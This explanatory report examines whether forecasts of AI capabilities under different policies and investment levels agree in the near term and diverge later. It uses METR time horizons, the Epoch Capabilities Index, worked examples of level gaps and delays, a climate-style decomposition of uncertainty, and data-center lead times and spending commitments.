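# Do forecasts of AI capabilities under different policies and levels of investment agree at first and diverge later?

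## Forecasting AI capabilities under stated conditions

A forecast of AI capabilities is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by some date. Companies use these forecasts to plan data centers, and governments use them to decide what to regulate and when. Their budgets and laws also affect how fast AI improves, so comparing forecasts for different choices is often more useful to them than a single forecast. For example, a government could compare how capable the best AI systems would be after two years, and after ten, if it capped the computing power developers may use to build new systems or if it left developers alone. The same comparison could be made between yearly spending on AI chips that keeps growing and spending that falls by half.

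One hypothesis, not yet confirmed, is that forecasts under different policies and levels of investment will be close at two years and far apart at ten. Companies have already paid for much of the computing capacity that will be available in the near future, and new laws and budgets take time to have an effect. If the hypothesis is right, a planner can use a near-term forecast without knowing which policy will be adopted, and needs separate plans only for later years.

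### What goes into AI progress

The four main inputs to AI progress are compute (the amount of computation available for training, experiments and running AI), algorithms, data and researchers. *AI in 2030*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, gives growth rates for several of them. Compute for the largest training runs has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010. Training datasets recently grew 2.7-fold a year. The total installed capacity of leading AI chips is growing about 2.3-fold a year, more slowly than compute for the largest runs.

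Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Forecasters often account for this by using effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If compute grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability, effective compute grows eightfold.

Epoch AI treats compute as the main driver of AI progress. It argues that the most valuable new algorithms are those that let developers use more compute, that researchers probably need compute to discover them, and that compute can increasingly generate training data. On this view, a cut in chip spending would eventually slow progress in algorithms and data too. But Epoch AI calls the role of algorithms a key uncertainty, which matters a great deal for comparing policies. If researchers can find better methods without ever larger experiments,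 a limit on chips will slow progress less than the compute figures alone would lead us to expect.

AI has recently become an input to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own, alongside data, human labor and compute. OpenAI asked its researchers, in two separate questions, how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to keep these agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount.

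### How forecasters measure capability

Comparing two futures requires a common scale. The best-known is the time horizon used by the nonprofit evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It indicates how hard a task the AI can manage rather than how long the AI works, since the AI usually finishes several times faster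 than the human.

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now manage tasks of about a work week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

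These readings are rough. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the latest doubling time, progress from 5 to 66 hours takes about 13 months, so two scenarios a year apart could both have fit that one measurement. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it used then. The November update added much longer tasks.

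The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI) into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that technique. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174 in Epoch AI's November 2026 brief, well above the earlier trend.

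Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five index points. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every four months, which is close to what METR measures directly. A steady gap on the index therefore corresponds to a steady ratio in task length. Two scenarios ten points apart look fairly similar on a chart of the index, but AI systems in one can handle tasks four times as long as in the other.

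Neither scale measures ordinary work very well. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, unlike in most jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees. Naam estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, whereas the index implies horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI reports that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, which is fast improvement but from a much lower base than the benchmarks suggest. A policy could therefore make a large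 difference to test scores and a small one to useful work, or the reverse, so forecasters have to say which of the two they are predicting.

Many forecasts estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as the full automation of coding or of AI research, instead of using a scale. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one such model, which estimates when AI will do nearly all AI research. Milestones are easy to understand, but the answers depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Even when the definition stayed the same, rephrasing the question moved answers by ten to fifteen years.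 A difference that large could easily exceed the effect of a policy, so comparing scenarios is only meaningful if both use the same milestone and wording.

### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

An unconditional forecast states what the forecaster expects, all things considered. For example, fasterplease reports in *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance of an AI system able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

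A conditional forecast states what will happen if a given condition holds, without asserting that it will hold. *AI in 2030* consists largely of conditional forecasts. For example, Epoch AI argues that if investment keeps growing, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. The condition is part of a scenario, which is a stated set of assumptions about policy, investment or technology used to make a forecast. Governance scenarios differ in their laws, agreements or restrictions on AI, while investment scenarios differ in how much money goes into chips, data centers and research.

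An unconditional forecast is an average of conditional ones, weighted by how likely each scenario is, so it cannot show whether policy matters. Suppose for illustration that the chance of strict regulation is 20%. A forecaster who thinks regulation is decisive could reach Clark's 60% by giving the milestone a 70% chance without regulation and a 20% chance with it, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A forecaster who thinks regulation is irrelevant could reach the same figure by giving the milestone a 60% chance in both cases.

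Some well-known texts about the future of AI are narratives. AI 2027, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, tells a detailed story in which AI comes to automate its own development. Naam notes that the accompanying forecast had AI completing, by late 2026, software tasks that take people months. A narrative can show how one event might lead to another, but each added detail makes the story less probable, and readers cannot easily tell which details the authors would bet on. Other texts are recommendations written as scenarios. An author who describes a treaty in 2028, a cap on large training runs and a safe decade afterwards is arguing for the treaty. The scenario may contain a conditional forecast about capabilities under the cap, but the author chose it for its merits and probably put less effort into describing the world without the treaty.

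The condition in a conditional forecast can itself be evidence about AI capabilities. *AI #173*, by thezvi, recounts that in June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning of a way to get Fable to help find security flaws. Officials acted because they thought the model was dangerously capable. A forecaster asked to suppose that the government restricts AI in 2028 may reasonably infer that AI in 2028 is alarming, and so predict higher capabilities with the restriction than without it. That prediction can be correct without showing what the restriction does. A question meant to measure a policy's effect has to hold everything before the policy fixed.

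### The hypothesis of early agreement and later divergence

The hypothesis is that forecasts of one capability measure, made under two scenarios that share a past but differ in policy or investment from today onward, will be nearly the same for the first few years and then diverge by a large and growing amount.

The hypothesis requires growth rates to stay nearly equal for a while, because even forecasts that start from the same point soon disagree if their growth rates differ substantially. Suppose a spending cut immediately lengthened the doubling time of the time horizon from 3.6 months to seven months. After two years, the horizon would have grown about 100-fold without the cut and 11-fold with it, so the forecasts would clearly disagree. If the cut instead had no effect for the first 18 months, the two horizons would differ by less than a factor of two after two years. The hypothesis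 rests on four assumptions about why growth rates would stay nearly equal at first and what would happen next.

Committed capacity is the most concrete of the four. Developers are already planning and building the large computing clusters of the next few years, and a change of policy today may not stop them. Epoch AI makes a similar point about medicine, where any drug that wins approval through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development. Committed chips limit how far two scenarios can differ in total compute, but capabilities also depend on how developers use that compute, which the chips constrain much less. Epoch AI estimates that a single frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it operates, so a developer could in principle run a much larger one without buying more chips. A government could also forbid such a run without closing any data centers.

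The hypothesis also assumes that laws and budgets take time to have an effect. The June 2026 shutdown challenges this assumption because it immediately cut users off from two leading models, although Anthropic still had the trained models. The assumption is more plausible for what developers can build than for what the public can use, and forecasts of the two should be kept separate.

Later divergence depends on feedback that enlarges small differences. Better AI speeds up AI research, and it also earns revenue that pays for more compute. A METR study of Anthropic's internal data now provides some direct evidence for the research effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in this study, capabilities on the company's own index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the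 current speed-up to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also judged that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive, and METR describes the 80% figure as very uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The cause of the acceleration matters for the hypothesis because acceleration from spending would fade under a lower budget, while acceleration from AI research might partly continue. Strong feedback makes the eventual gap between forecasts larger, but it also makes them diverge sooner. At 1.9 times the old pace, two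 calendar years contain nearly four years of progress at the old pace, so "the first few years" may be too long a period in which to expect agreement.

The remaining assumption is that no strong force closes the gap again. Unused compute or knowledge might build up during a restriction, creating an overhang that allows faster progress once the restriction ends. The faster scenario might also run into a limit. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists work by Phil Trammell on one possible limit, the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining the results. If forces like these are strong, the two forecasts would diverge for some years and then converge.

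Forecasts that test these assumptions would be useful to policymakers, but Sarma and colleagues conclude that policymakers seldom get them. This is an expert judgment, since their review was not systematic. They argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance is little help to an official who wants to know whether a particular action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how timelines and capabilities would change under different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios. Their review largely assumes that current trends in investment and scaling will persist, and it does not develop the possibility of a long stagnation. Even so, their view of what forecasts are good for resembles the hypothesis. They think trends such as compute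 and investment have predictive value for near-term action, but for longer-term preparation they value forecasting more as a way to clarify the options.

The most direct test would be to ask the same people to forecast one capability at several dates under several policy and investment scenarios. Clark gave only one probability, for one date, and in *AI in 2030* Epoch AI worked out the consequences of only one continuing trend. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking questions of this kind but did not ask any themselves, because they reviewed published forecasts and collected no new data.

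## Measuring when two scenario forecasts have separated

The level gap between two forecasts is the difference in predicted AI capability at the same date, and the delay is the difference between the dates at which they predict the same capability will be reached. On a chart with time on the horizontal axis, the level gap is the vertical distance between the curves and the delay is the horizontal distance. Either can look large or small depending on the scale, so anyone who claims that two forecasts agree has to specify the measure and the scale.

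### Level gap and delay in a worked example

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour today, and the horizon doubles every 7 months in both scenarios for the first two years. After that, it keeps doubling every 7 months in the fast scenario but takes 14 months to double in the slow one, perhaps because of a cut in spending.

One year after the split, the fast scenario has gained 12/7 = 1.71 doublings and the slow one 12/14 = 0.86. The difference is 0.86 doublings, so the fast forecast is 2^0.86, or about 1.8, times the slow one. Three years after the split, the difference is 2.57 doublings and the ratio is 5.9.

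| Year | Fast scenario (hours) | Slow scenario (hours) | Ratio | Difference (hours) | Slow scenario catches up to this fast level in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 1.0 | 0 | year 2 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 15.8 | year 4 |
| 5 | 380 | 64 | 5.9 | 316 | year 8 |
| 10 | 144,700 | 1,250 | 116 | 143,500 | year 18 |

The last column gives the delay. A milestone that needs a horizon of 380 hours arrives in year 5 on the fast path. Reaching it takes 5.14 doublings after the split, or 72 months at the slower rate, so it arrives three years later on the slow path, in year 8.

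The delay is shorter when measured from the slow scenario. In year 5 the slow scenario has a horizon of 64 hours, which the fast scenario reached 18 months earlier, halfway through year 4. An analyst could truthfully say either that the slow scenario in year 5 is 18 months behind the fast one, or that it needs three more years to reach the fast scenario's year-5 horizon.

The 7-month doubling time is a historical rate. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The current doubling time is about 3.6 months. If it instead went from 3.6 to 7.2 months at the split, the ratio would be 3.2 after one year and 32 after three, but the delay would not change. Halving the growth rate doubles the time needed to reach a milestone, whatever the original rate, so a milestone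 due three years after the split would still arrive three years late. The delay is therefore a more stable quantity to forecast than the ratio when a policy is expected to slow progress by some fraction.

Converting a gap in level into a delay requires a growth rate. Naam points out that even a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings. That is almost four years of progress if each doubling takes 7 months, and two years at the current rate.

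### How the scale changes the answer

When two exponential trends grow at different rates, the gap between their logarithms grows linearly. In the example, it grows by 0.86 doublings a year after the split. Measured in hours, the gap is 16 after one year, 316 after three and 143,500 after eight. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would be about 4, 13 and 34 points after the same intervals, using Naam's rule of thumb of five points per doubling.

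On a linear chart in hours that includes year 10, the two scenarios would look identical for far longer than two years. The gap of 316 hours in year 5 would take up about 0.2% of the chart's height. In raw units, any two exponentials with different growth rates appear to agree early and diverge sharply later, even if the rates differ from the first day, so such a chart is no evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns growth rates, and testing it requires ratios or logarithms.

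Checking whether each scenario has passed a milestone gives a different pattern again. The fast scenario reaches 380 hours first, and three years later both scenarios have passed it. The yes-or-no answers therefore match, then differ, then match again, although the capabilities keep moving apart throughout.

The logarithm of the time horizon is not a perfect scale either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to linear in the logarithm elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two scenarios whose horizons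 differed tenfold within the flat region would have differed very little in underlying ability. The leading models are well past that region on software tasks, so it complicates the interpretation of past progress more than the comparison of future scenarios, unless there is another flat region among much longer tasks.

The choice of tasks also matters. A main author on METR's original time horizon study reports, in a note on the measure's limits, that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The other domains show similar exponential trends at different levels, so the ratio between two scenarios' horizons might carry over from one domain to another, but the difference in hours would not. According to the note, doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation, partly because an AI that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways.

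### When the gap exceeds measurement error

Two forecasts can differ before anyone could measure the difference in actual capabilities. According to the same METR note, error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The gap in the example takes 14 months to reach a factor of two, so even if a policy halved the growth rate immediately, the difference would stay within the error bars of a single measurement for more than a year. If growth started from the current rate of progress instead, the gap would reach a factor of two in about seven months.

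METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, for example, but the note's author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Those two values differ by a factor of 1.9, slightly more than the gap between the two scenarios a year after they split.

Only one scenario ever happens, so an observer who wants to know whether a spending cut slowed AI has to compare measurements of the actual world with a projection of the world without the cut, and the projection has its own errors. If both scenarios could be measured, with independent errors, the error in their ratio would be about 1.4 times the error in either one, in logarithms, and the wait would be 20 months. The errors are partly shared, because every model attempts the same tasks, which makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise.

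Recent measurements are more uncertain than the historical factor of two. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* attributes the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to a shortage of very long tasks and to guesswork about how long those tasks take people. The upper end of the interval, 66 hours, is 5.5 times the central estimate of 12 hours, or almost 2.5 doublings. In the example, the gap between the two forecasts takes nearly three years to grow that large. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell from this estimate, which comes from the best-known measure of AI progress, whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact.

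Adding tasks can make the estimates more precise. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 long tasks and estimated how long the others would take. Models have since improved enough that Kinniment and colleagues describe AI capabilities as getting harder to measure, so better tests may only keep the uncertainty from growing.

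The growth rate of time horizons is considerably more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Similarly, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate benchmark, puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to the 131 days (4.3 months) METR found for models since 2023.

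An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the estimated level gap, because it cancels out of the ratio, but it does change the estimated delay. If all true horizons were 2.3 times as long as measured, the 380-hour milestone would arrive about 8 months sooner on the fast path and 17 months sooner on the slow one, and the delay would shrink from 36 months to 28.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is only partly reassuring about growth rates. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which would affect the estimated doubling time. METR's change of task set alone shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a bigger shift than any in the reanalysis.

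### Dividing the uncertainty by source

Measurement error tells us when a gap becomes visible. A planner also wants to know how much of the uncertainty about a future date comes from not knowing which policy or budget will be in place, since only that part would disappear if someone announced the policy today. Climate science has a standard method for this. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions*, took temperature predictions from 15 climate models, each run under the same three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, and divided the spread among the 45 predictions into three parts:

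- Internal variability (V) is the natural fluctuation of the climate from year to year or decade to decade. Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve to each prediction and used the variance of what was left over. They treated it as constant over time.
- Model uncertainty (M) is the disagreement between models that assume the same emissions. They calculated the variance across models within each scenario and averaged it over the three scenarios, giving more weight to models that had reproduced past warming well.
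- Scenario uncertainty (S) is the variance between the three scenarios' average predictions.

The total variance is V + M + S, if the three sources do not interact. The scenario share is S divided by this total.

From 2000 until around 2025, the three emissions scenarios gave nearly identical temperature predictions, because emissions affect temperature with a delay. Scenario uncertainty contributed very little to total uncertainty for roughly the first 30 years. In the first decade, internal variability accounted for 40% to 60% of the total in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest part almost everywhere. By the ninth, scenario uncertainty dominated over much of the globe, but not at high latitudes, where differences between models were still larger than differences between scenarios. These climate predictions show, over decades, the pattern hypothesized for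 AI forecasts.

We can apply the same method to the worked example by measuring everything in doublings and weighting the two scenarios equally. Measurement error replaces internal variability. If the 95% interval for that error is a factor of two each way, the standard deviation is about 0.5 doublings, so V = 0.5² = 0.25.

For model uncertainty, suppose that forecasters' uncertainty about the long-run growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings a year. METR's interval around its 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, or from 3.4 doublings a year down to 2.3. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 0.3. The interval in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, 3.8 to 5.8 months, gives nearly the same figure. An error in the growth rate adds to the forecast's error every year, so M = (0.3t)² after t years.

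The two scenarios move apart by 0.86 doublings a year from year 2. If they are equally likely, each lies half the gap from their average, so S is zero until year 2 and (0.43(t − 2))² after that.

| Year | Measurement error | Model uncertainty | Scenario share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| 2 | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| 5 | 6% | 54% | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 43% | 56% |

The scenario share passes 50% shortly after year 7. It then levels off near 67%, because the other two parts both grow with the square of time and measurement error becomes negligible by comparison.

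A scenario share of zero means only that knowing the policy would not improve the forecast. The forecast can still be inaccurate. In year 2 of the worked example, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.78 doublings, a factor of 1.7 in task length. Hawkins and Sutton also found that the uncertainty in global temperature predictions was smallest relative to the expected change at a lead of about 40 years, after the trend had outgrown the natural fluctuations and before the scenarios had spread far apart. The worked example has a similar minimum at two to three years.

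These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If the policy takes effect at once instead of after two years, the scenario share is 35% in year 1 and 55% in year 2. If the slow scenario has only a 20% chance, the share in year 10 falls from 56% to 45%. Uncertainty about the growth rate matters most, and 0.3 doublings a year is probably too low, because it reflects uncertainty about average past growth and little of the uncertainty about how that growth might change. METR's interval for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, would by itself imply a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 doublings a year if the old pace was one doubling every 7 months. Using 0.6 instead of 0.3 leaves the scenarios just as far apart, but the scenario share is 15% in year 5 and never rises above about a third, because uncertainty about AI progress in general outweighs uncertainty about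 policy.

### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate models differ in their details, but they all represent the same physical system and follow the same basic laws. AI forecasters have no such shared model and do not even agree on the shape of the curve. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise faster and faster toward infinity. It rejects an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* disputes that the data can settle the curve's shape, although its estimate of the doubling time under exponential growth, 4.3 months, is close to METR's own.

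The shape of the curve has little effect on forecasts for next year but a very large effect on forecasts for 2035. The METR note describes a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which one parameter controls how quickly successive doublings get easier. Changing only that parameter moves the forecast arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. This 22-year range is far larger than the three-year delay in the worked example, and there is little data to narrow it.

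Without an agreed model, it is also harder to separate model uncertainty from scenario uncertainty. The 15 climate models differed in how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause, but emissions affected warming in all of them. AI forecasters disagree about whether a cut in spending or compute would slow progress much, which depends on how compute translates into longer time horizons. Suppose that half of them expect the cut to double the doubling time, as in the worked example, and the other half expect it to have no effect. The average gap between scenarios is then half as large, the method counts the forecasters' disagreement about the cut as model uncertainty, and the scenario share in year 10 drops from 56% to 16%. A small scenario share can therefore mean either that forecasters agree a policy is unimportant or that they are deeply divided about whether it is important, and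 a planner should react very differently in the two cases. Publishing each forecaster's own gap between scenarios, as well as the average, would show which case applies.

Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge weaknesses in their method that apply at least as strongly to AI. They used only three emissions scenarios, and a different set would have changed the scenario share. An AI forecaster can make that share almost as large as they like by including a scenario in which training halts worldwide. Hawkins and Sutton also measured how much predictions differ from one another, not how far those predictions turn out to be from the truth. Forecasters who all make the same mistake will show little model uncertainty, and only comparing their forecasts with outcomes can reveal the mistake.

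Policies can also take effect far faster in AI than in climate. Greenhouse gases build up over decades and the oceans warm slowly, so cutting emissions of these gases can't change global temperature much within a few years. Hawkins and Sutton allow one exception to their near-term findings, for pollution that forms aerosols, because aerosols stay in the atmosphere only briefly. Some AI policies may resemble that exception, since a government can order a company to withdraw a model within days. Even for the slower effects of budgets and construction, the lag is at most a few years. That is not much longer than the 14 months it takes for a gap to exceed measurement error at the historical rate of progress. If measured capabilities stay on trend for a year after a policy changes, the policy may not have taken effect yet, or it may have taken effect at once but changed capabilities too little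 to distinguish from measurement error.

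## Compute already ordered and the lead time of new capacity

The lead time of new computing capacity is the time between deciding to build it and being able to use it. During that time, scenarios with very different budgets contain almost the same amount of compute because they all rely on capacity that was already committed. Once new capacity arrives, the amounts can diverge.

### How long new capacity takes

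Larger projects take longer. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated lead times for six ways of getting more compute, from renting GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) to building a new chip factory.

| Way of getting compute | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
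| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Renting is quick because the chips are already running in a data center. A buyer of tens of thousands of chips has to wait for delivery, and Meta once waited six months for 10,000. A buyer spending a few billion dollars often needs a new building and a power supply for it. At tens of billions, the capacity of chip factories also becomes a limit. New equipment for an existing factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and more time to install and tune. A new factory takes around three years to build, and permits can add several more.

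These figures suggest that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would push this back to around 2035. The lead time grows by only about two years over that range, but the total delay is larger because delays accumulate as investors wait to see what each stage earns before paying for the next. Epoch AI was unsure how large this effect is and thought an increase of only four months per tenfold step was plausible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's compute spending was still tripling every year in November 2026, so the slowdown is not obvious there so far.

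Actual build times are close to the middle rows of the table. The large US sites that Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. Epoch AI allows about 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior and installing and connecting the chips.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 US projects, finds that build times have shortened by five months. This covers only projects that have broken ground, not those still waiting for permits or a grid connection. Meta's Hyperion site is an example of the trend toward faster construction. The 2025 essay forecast it for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's later data put it at the start of 2028.

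Data centers take so long to build that near-term capacity can be forecast fairly well from projects already under way. In June 2026, the same data showed no site much larger than Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI reviewed every known project that could become the largest data center and concluded that the size of the largest was unlikely to grow faster than its existing trend through 2028. It considers delays more likely than early openings.

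### The stock equation

A simple equation shows how lead times delay the effect of a decision:

K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t − 1) + O(t − L)

K(t) is the stock of compute in year t, d is the fraction of the stock that operators retire each year, and O(t − L) is the compute ordered L years earlier, which arrives in year t. Next year's stock is what operators keep from this year's plus the orders from L years before. If L is two years, nothing ordered this year appears in next year's stock.

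Suppose the stock of compute is 1 today and would grow 2.2-fold a year without cuts. Operators retire 20% of it each year, and the lead time is two years. The table compares this baseline with two cuts that start today. In one, buyers halve all new orders from their planned level. In the other, they hold spending at last year's level, and their orders grow only because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, the historical rate Epoch AI uses.

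| Year | Baseline stock | Orders halved | Spending flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 7.3 (32% lower) | 7.9 (26% lower) |
| 4 | 23.4 | 13.3 (43% lower) | 11.5 (51% lower) |
| 5 | 51.5 | 27.0 (48% lower) | 16.0 (69% lower) |

For example, the baseline stock in year 3 consists of 3.9 units that survive from year 2 and 6.8 units of new deliveries. Halving the deliveries removes 3.4 units, or 32% of that stock.

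Once the forecasts start to diverge, the gap between them widens quickly, because AI compute is growing so fast that nearly two thirds of the compute in any year arrived during that year.

The later effect depends on the kind of cut. Halving orders lowers the stock by at most 50%, after which it grows 2.2-fold a year again. The stock is about 6 months behind the baseline in year 3 and never more than 10.5 months behind. Flat spending lowers the stock less at first, but the gap keeps growing because the growth rate has fallen. The hypothesis of a large and growing gap therefore requires a lasting change in the growth of investment, since a single cut of any size doesn't produce such a gap through the compute stock alone. These figures don't measure how much capability is lost along with the compute.

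The retirement rate makes little difference. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), an analysis for the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, gives AI chips a useful life of four to six years, which suggests retiring about a fifth of the stock each year. The true rate is probably lower, because most chips in a fast-growing stock are new. With no retirement, halving orders would lower the stock by 27% in year 3 and 40% in year 4. The lead time matters much more, since if it were one year, the 32% drop would come in year 2.

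### What companies have committed to spend

ITHome's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛* cites a Bloomberg count showing that the five largest data center builders had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, including equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet alone had committed to over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta to over $800 billion. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley also found about $3 trillion in commitments that don't appear on balance sheets, for a different group of seven companies, on top of $770 billion in debt and leases that do.

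Capital spending in 2026 is a better guide to how much capacity will arrive soon. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts four companies' combined guidance at $720–740 billion. The table lists this guidance alongside the leases each company had signed but not yet started, from a Reuters tally in CNA's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*. Meta's lease figure includes $68 billion signed in July.

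| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Leases signed but not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $137 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $85 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $329 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $347 billion |
| Oracle | not in the count | $260 billion |

The $3 trillion overstates how much near-term compute is already committed. Some of it is for things other than data centers, such as Meta's consumer devices and Alphabet's and Amazon's content licenses. Much of the rest is spread over decades. Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, so its $260 billion comes to roughly $15 billion a year. But the buildings are due soon, since these leases begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029. The $1.9 trillion in purchases equals about two and a half years of the four companies' capital spending at the 2026 rate. If most of it were for chips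 and buildings, that would be consistent with the two-year lead time in the example, but the published totals don't show how much of it is.

### How binding the commitments are

A company that signs a lease or a purchase contract has promised to pay, and under the take-or-pay contracts that Lee and Greenbaum describe, it pays whether or not it uses the capacity. According to the Reuters tally, companies could be left paying for costly capacity that is hard to shed if demand disappoints. However, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that some leases let the tenant avoid future payments under certain conditions, according to Investor.bg's *Oracle оглавява вълната от наеми на центрове за данни*. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the total these clauses cover.

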